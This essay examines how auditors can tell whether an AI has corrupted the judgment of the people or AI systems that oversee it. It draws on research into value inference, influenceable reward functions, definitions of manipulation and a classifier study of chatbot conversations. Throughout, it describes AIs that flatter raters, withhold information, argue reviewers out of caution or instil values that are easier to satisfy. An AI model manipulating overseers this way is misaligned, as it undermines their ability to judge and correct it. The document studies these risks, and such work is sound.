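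Developers can measure how the order of material affects an AI overseer's verdict by restoring the same snapshot many times and giving each copy the same material in a different order. Testing people requires a separate group for each order, which quickly becomes expensive. If half of the orders lead to the exposed overseer's new verdict and half lead back to the old one, an auditor who tries only one order will report the change as reproduced or not reproduced depending on which order they used.

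## What standard of good judgment each pattern assumes

An auditor who has people reflect in only one order assumes a view of how people ought to reflect, perhaps without noticing. The other patterns also assume a standard of good judgment, because calling a change corruption implies that it did not improve judgment.

Part of what each pattern shows doesn't depend on any standard of good judgment. Whether an AI's arguments changed a panel's verdicts is a question of cause and effect, so two people can agree on the answer even if they disagree about every case the panel judged. In the invented example, the discussions seem to have added 28 approvals. Whether someone welcomes that increase or worries about it depends on whether they thought the panel had been too strict, but neither reaction is a reason to dispute the number.

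| Pattern | What it can show without a normative standard | What someone must add before it shows corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts drift toward the AI's side | Which way verdicts moved and, with a suitable comparison, that the AI moved them | A view of how often the AI was right |
| Changes are concentrated on discussed cases | That the discussions changed verdicts, if a lottery chose the cases | A view of which reasons for changing a verdict are good |
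| Verdicts follow the side the AI is assigned | That the verdict depends on a coin flip | One right answer per case, which gives a minimum error rate, and a comparison with the overseer before exposure |
| Belief changes are incoherent | That beliefs move in a predictable direction | Probability theory as the rule for changing beliefs, and reasonable starting probabilities |
| Accuracy on checkable cases falls | That verdicts match a particular list of answers less often | Agreement that the list is right, a view of which mistakes matter most, and an assumption that judgment changed in the same way on cases nobody can check |
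| Independent reflection does not reproduce the change | That people reflecting without the AI reached a different verdict | A view of who should reflect, on what material and for how long |

Some standards in the last column, such as probability theory or an answer key that several experts have checked separately, will draw few objections. People will find it much harder to agree on how often the AI was right or which reasons are good, because those who disagree about the verdicts will usually disagree about these too.

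### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing an overseer's verdicts, however many, is not enough to work out what she values, so more data cannot supply the missing standard. Even if we could predict every verdict she would ever give, we could not tell from those verdicts alone whether exposure to AI had led her away from her values.

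They describe a person with three objects. The behaviour π is what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function R gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. An explanation of the person is a pair of p and R, and it fits if

p(R) = π

The observer in their model already knows π exactly, so further observation cannot help.

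Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy π, because we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. On such an explanation, an overseer who rejects dangerous code might value dangerous code but have a planner that rejects it regardless.

Nobody would believe that, and the obvious way to exclude it is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Their argument that this does not help has four steps:

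1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can run the planner on the reward function and get the behaviour. So a description of the pair, plus one short instruction, is also a description of the behaviour, and it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum. The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or wants exactly what she does at each moment and always chooses it, or wants exactly the opposite and always chooses the worst option. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines.
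3. A believable explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would need the size of that effect for every product, and it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This step is an argument and not a proof.
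4. Every explanation has a mirror image. If we reverse all the values and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the description hardly grows. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a one-letter name for the right explanation, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

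People judge one another's values every day. When a friend runs for a train and misses it, nobody concludes that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people often agree in such judgments, they must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from watching behaviour. On this account, we can know what an overseer values only by making some of those assumptions ourselves.

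### New values, or old values overridden

The same problem arises with a changed verdict record. Let p now be the probability, on the evidence, that a program is good, and let k be how many times worse an overseer thinks it is to approve a bad program than to reject a good one. If she acts on her values, she approves when

p/(1 − p) > k

Suppose that before exposure she approved every program above 90%, which means that k was 9. A year later she approves every program above 75%. One explanation is that k has fallen to 3, so she has new values. Another is that k is still 9, but her conversations with the AI have left her treating the odds as three times better than the evidence supports. She then approves when

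3p/(1 − p) > 9

and this is also true of every program above 75%. The two explanations agree on every verdict in the log and on every verdict she will ever give.

Recording her probabilities would help tell this pair apart. If she is overconfident, only 75% of the programs she rates 90% likely to be good will turn out to be good. But she might correctly rate them at 75%, still think approving a bad program is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, and approve them because months of arguing with the AI have worn her down. Auditors can rule out some versions of "same values, now overridden" by collecting more kinds of data, but not all.

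Armstrong and Mindermann give a formal version in which an AI can either leave a person alone or change how the person behaves from then on. After the AI steps in, the person acts exactly as someone with different values would. This behaviour fits a rational person who has one set of values if left alone and another if not, but it fits equally well a person whose values never changed and whom the AI has forced to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function badly, so an observer must settle on a reward function before detecting any overriding. By that definition, an AI that fails to help someone become fully rational is also overriding them, because the model has no natural baseline for measuring interference.

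They also show why an AI that sincerely tries to serve people might choose the wrong explanation. Suppose it assigns a 99% chance to a person's old values being the real ones, and a 1% chance to the real ones being whatever values it instils. Instilling new values can still have the higher expected score if the new values are extremely easy to satisfy and satisfying them interferes little with satisfying the old ones.

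Looking inside the overseer may help when its behaviour does not. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Calling fits both of these opposite motives. But if Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose.

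Developers can examine an AI overseer in a way that nobody can examine a person, and they can compare it with an earlier snapshot. They would still need to establish that the parts of the system mean what they seem to mean, as Armstrong and Mindermann caution about the variables in Alice's program. They would also have to decide whether a changed part was one of the overseer's values or something that interferes with them.

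### Whose values count when an AI can change them

If the record can't reveal which values are the real ones, someone has to choose which values to use. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens under eight such choices. Models of an AI that serves a person usually give the person one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI can change that state.

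The main example is Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. Seeing the first one scores −100 by his present values, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new values each additional one scores +100. Before the change, he would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and afterward he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. No course of action is best by both sets of values.

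Changing the story but not the numbers can make the influence look welcome. If the material is piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later would not give up, the same model describes a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify which influence is legitimate. The table gives their eight choices.

| Whose values the AI serves | What can go wrong |
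|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by turning them into someone easier to please, as with Bob from the third conspiracy theory onward |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence pays if the person finally approves |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds them to views they might rightly have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those values |
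| The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their values to develop as they would have without it | The AI can often do nothing useful |
| The person's at this moment, with no thought for later | The AI can still gain from influence that works at once, such as clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
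| Every set they might come to hold, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing passes |

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the clearest case against serving a person's original values. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps urging him on after he has become one and found that he dislikes the life.

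These examples are tiny and show only that each choice can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the designers know all the values a person might have and how the AI would change them. Real designers know much less, but each choice can fail even with that knowledge, so ignorance does not cause the difficulty.

The second choice in the table resembles ordinary practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a rater usually judges an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way may gain by persuading the rater through flattery, an authoritative tone or withheld information. The AI can then change the overseer's final verdict, which is also the measure of its work.

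### The earlier self, the later self and the idealized self

For overseers, the starting values come from a snapshot or an earlier record of verdicts. Using those values as the final standard is attractive because the AI cannot have influenced them during the exposure in question. For example, a developer could restore last year's copy of an AI overseer and reject any change of standards that the copy would not accept.

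Judging by the overseer's initial values would also reject much of what the overseer had learned. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client's initial preferences, including a preference for unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Those initial values may also have been shaped by earlier influence. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first asks what he wants, serving his initial values means keeping him a conspiracy theorist. Asking again every few months would not necessarily fix this, because he would ask each time to stay as he is.

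The argument for trusting an overseer's later judgment is that people usually refine their views over time. An overseer who has judged a thousand programs knows things she did not know after ten, so it seems perverse to let her earlier verdicts overrule her later ones. But the more thoroughly she has been manipulated, the more sincerely she will approve of the manipulation, so this standard is least reliable when the harm is greatest.

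Requiring the overseer's earlier and later selves to agree is the cautious compromise, similar to the last choice in the table. It would allow an AI to teach her a new way of finding bugs, which her earlier self would have been glad to learn, but not to change her mind in a way her earlier self would have resisted. That would exclude some of the most valuable learning, as when a strict reviewer comes to see that her strictness was doing more harm than good.

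One standard of good judgment is what the overseer's idealized self would conclude with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, object that these requirements are themselves preferences about which preferences to have. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and for them long, calm reflection would be a distortion. Asking the overseer which conditions she considers ideal brings back the choice between her earlier and later selves, which this standard seemed to avoid.

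The idealized self is still useful as a partial standard. Most people would rather form their values from true information than from false, so a change that depends on a false claim looks suspect whichever version of the self we use. The standard is less useful when sensible people disagree about the conditions for idealization, such as how much weight emotion should have.

### Judging how the change came about

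Another approach is to judge only the process that changed the values, without deciding which values are right. Much of the philosophical work on manipulation does this, and it has produced several competing definitions. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, begins with the idea that influence lies on a scale from rational persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. This definition is too broad, because dressing well for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet few people would call it manipulation.

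Daniel Susser and colleagues developed a popular alternative that defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of or could not easily become aware of. An auditor who uses this definition has to specify what must be hidden. If it is the source, every undeclared piece of AI-written text is manipulative. If it is the intended result, an AI that openly argues for approval is not manipulating anyone, however misleading its arguments. The definition would also exclude much open pressure, such as Klenk's example of a health assistant that tells a user "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal", or a coding assistant that scolds reviewers for their caution.

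Other definitions concern what the influence does to a person's reasoning. Franklin and colleagues describe the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and Ben Colburn's view that unconscious influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. These views fit the autocomplete experiments well, since most of the writers denied that the assistant had influenced them. They fit a one-sided selection of true facts badly, because an overseer may reflect hard on the selection, know exactly which facts persuaded her, and still end up misled.

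Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each reveals some cases and leaves others in the dark. An auditor who looks for hidden influence will check whether the assistant disclosed its aims, and one who looks for social pressure will examine its tone. Neither will find corruption that involves no manipulation, such as when the tired overseer approves a fluent plan.

Some writers on value change propose self-determination as the standard instead. They ask how far the person chose the process, and whether she could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. Someone who sets out to understand an unfamiliar kind of music and gradually comes to love it passes this test, while someone who comes to love the same music because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her fails it. A company could apply this test to overseers by checking whether they can switch the assistant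 off, ask for the opposing case and go back to working unaided.

People with different values can agree on this standard, but it doesn't fit overseers well. Exposure to the AI is part of their job, so they may have no choice about starting and no easy way to stop, even when the AI is an excellent teacher. People also sometimes want to give up the power to change course, as when a smoker asks a friend to lock away their cigarettes. And people can steer themselves into false beliefs, as many chatbot users seem to do.

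### A rubric for real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had to turn ideas like these into instructions for a classifier. They studied 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those that plainly raised no concern, such as technical work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233.

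The researchers looked for distortion in a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments and actions. For each, the model rated the potential for distortion from none to severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also judged whether the conversation contained evidence that the distortion had happened.

| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with evidence that it happened |
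|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

A value judgment counted as distorted only if the user adopted a value or moral stance from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. The instructions contrast this with "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents her values. Signs of learning include pushing back and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

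Finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred. The model saw only one conversation at a time, so a user who regretted a new opinion a month later would not be counted. The researchers had also found no real example to test this part of the classifier on. On the ratings of potential, which they could test, the model matched a human rater exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

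Even a perfect classifier with access to years of conversations would miss the worst cases, because the rubric for values requires the user to regret the change later. A user whose values an AI had thoroughly changed would feel that the new ones were authentically hers. The results for beliefs about reality suggest how many cases this requirement could miss. The rubric for those beliefs required the new belief to be false or unfounded but did not require regret, and the model found evidence of distortion in roughly 700 conversations. Most of those users still held the belief and expressed no regret, so requiring regret would have excluded most of these cases.

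Users' ratings are consistent with this. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with evidence of a distorted belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Those with evidence of a distorted action received a much lower share, probably because an action counted as distorted only if the user expressed regret.

A good defence of the rubric is that people have to discover their values for themselves, as Sharma and colleagues hold. A classifier that overruled someone's sincere account of her own values would do what the researchers fear chatbots will do. Deferring to people's own accounts is a reasonable default when they are deciding how to live, but it is less suitable for an overseer, whose tolerance for security flaws affects everyone who uses the software.

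The ratings of potential depend less on the user's view of herself. A conversation scored higher if the user kept asking the AI for moral verdicts, accepted them without argument or declared its judgment better than her own. Rating these behaviors didn't require the model to determine which values were right. But a high rating is only a warning, because asking someone wiser for moral advice is often sensible. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, nearly all the users sought the AI's verdict and few pushed back. They had chosen the conversation and could have ended it at any time, which is a problem for a standard based on self-determination alone.

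An AI that only endorsed a user's existing value judgments did not count as distorting them, because the user was expressing her own values. By that standard, an assistant that agrees with a reviewer until her mild preference for leniency becomes a firm principle would not be distorting her value judgments.

### Where widely shared standards are enough

Nearly everyone, whatever their values, accepts that a true verdict on a factual question is better than a false one, that probabilities should be coherent, and that a false claim is a bad reason to change one's mind. Philosophers sometimes call such standards thin because they leave open most questions about what to value.

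Thin standards are usually enough for factual verdicts, such as whether a program contains a particular flaw. These questions have right answers that somebody may eventually find, and anyone who disputes the answer key can produce evidence against it. If an overseer's accuracy falls on a fair sample of such questions, people with very different politics and moral views can agree that her judgment on them has become worse.

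Some disagreement remains even here, because auditors can start from different probabilities, and experts can share a mistake and put it in the answer key. More evidence tends to narrow these disagreements, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that more evidence of behaviour alone would not narrow a disagreement about which values are really the overseer's.

Most of an overseer's verdicts are only partly factual. An approval combines an estimate of how likely the program is to be safe with a decision about how high that likelihood must be. Suppose that exposure lowers k, which measures how much worse she considers approving a bad program than rejecting a good one, from 9 to 3, and leaves her estimates unchanged. She becomes more lenient but no worse at telling good programs from bad ones, and thin standards don't determine whether that is a change for the worse.

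Companies can reduce the problem by having overseers record only the probability that a program is safe, and by setting the approval threshold in advance, with written reasons. Auditors could then test the probabilities against checkable cases. The threshold would still express a value judgment, but an AI that argued with overseers about individual programs would have less opportunity to change it. An overseer who wanted to approve a program could still inflate her estimate, though repeated inflation would show up as overconfidence on the checkable cases.

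Auditors can also use thin standards to detect some corrupted value judgments. Suppose an overseer accepts more risk because an AI told her, falsely, that a certain flaw has never caused an accident. Auditors can correct the claim and see whether she changes her mind. If her view of acceptable risk depends on which side a coin flip assigned the AI to argue, most people would hesitate to call it her settled view, though an undecided person may reasonably be moved by the first good argument she hears.

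In a harder case, an AI openly and truthfully argues the overseer from 9 down to 3 over a year. She understands the arguments, can repeat them and could have stopped listening at any time. Some would say she had learned to weigh delay and lost benefits properly, and others that the AI had worn away a caution that protected the public. They disagree because they differ on how much risk is acceptable, which is what the overseer was there to judge.

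A company can still adopt a fixed requirement, such as treating a wrong approval as nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, and hold its overseers to it. An auditor can then show that an overseer has departed from the requirement without deciding whether she was corrupted. People who think the requirement is too strict will see the departure as an improvement.
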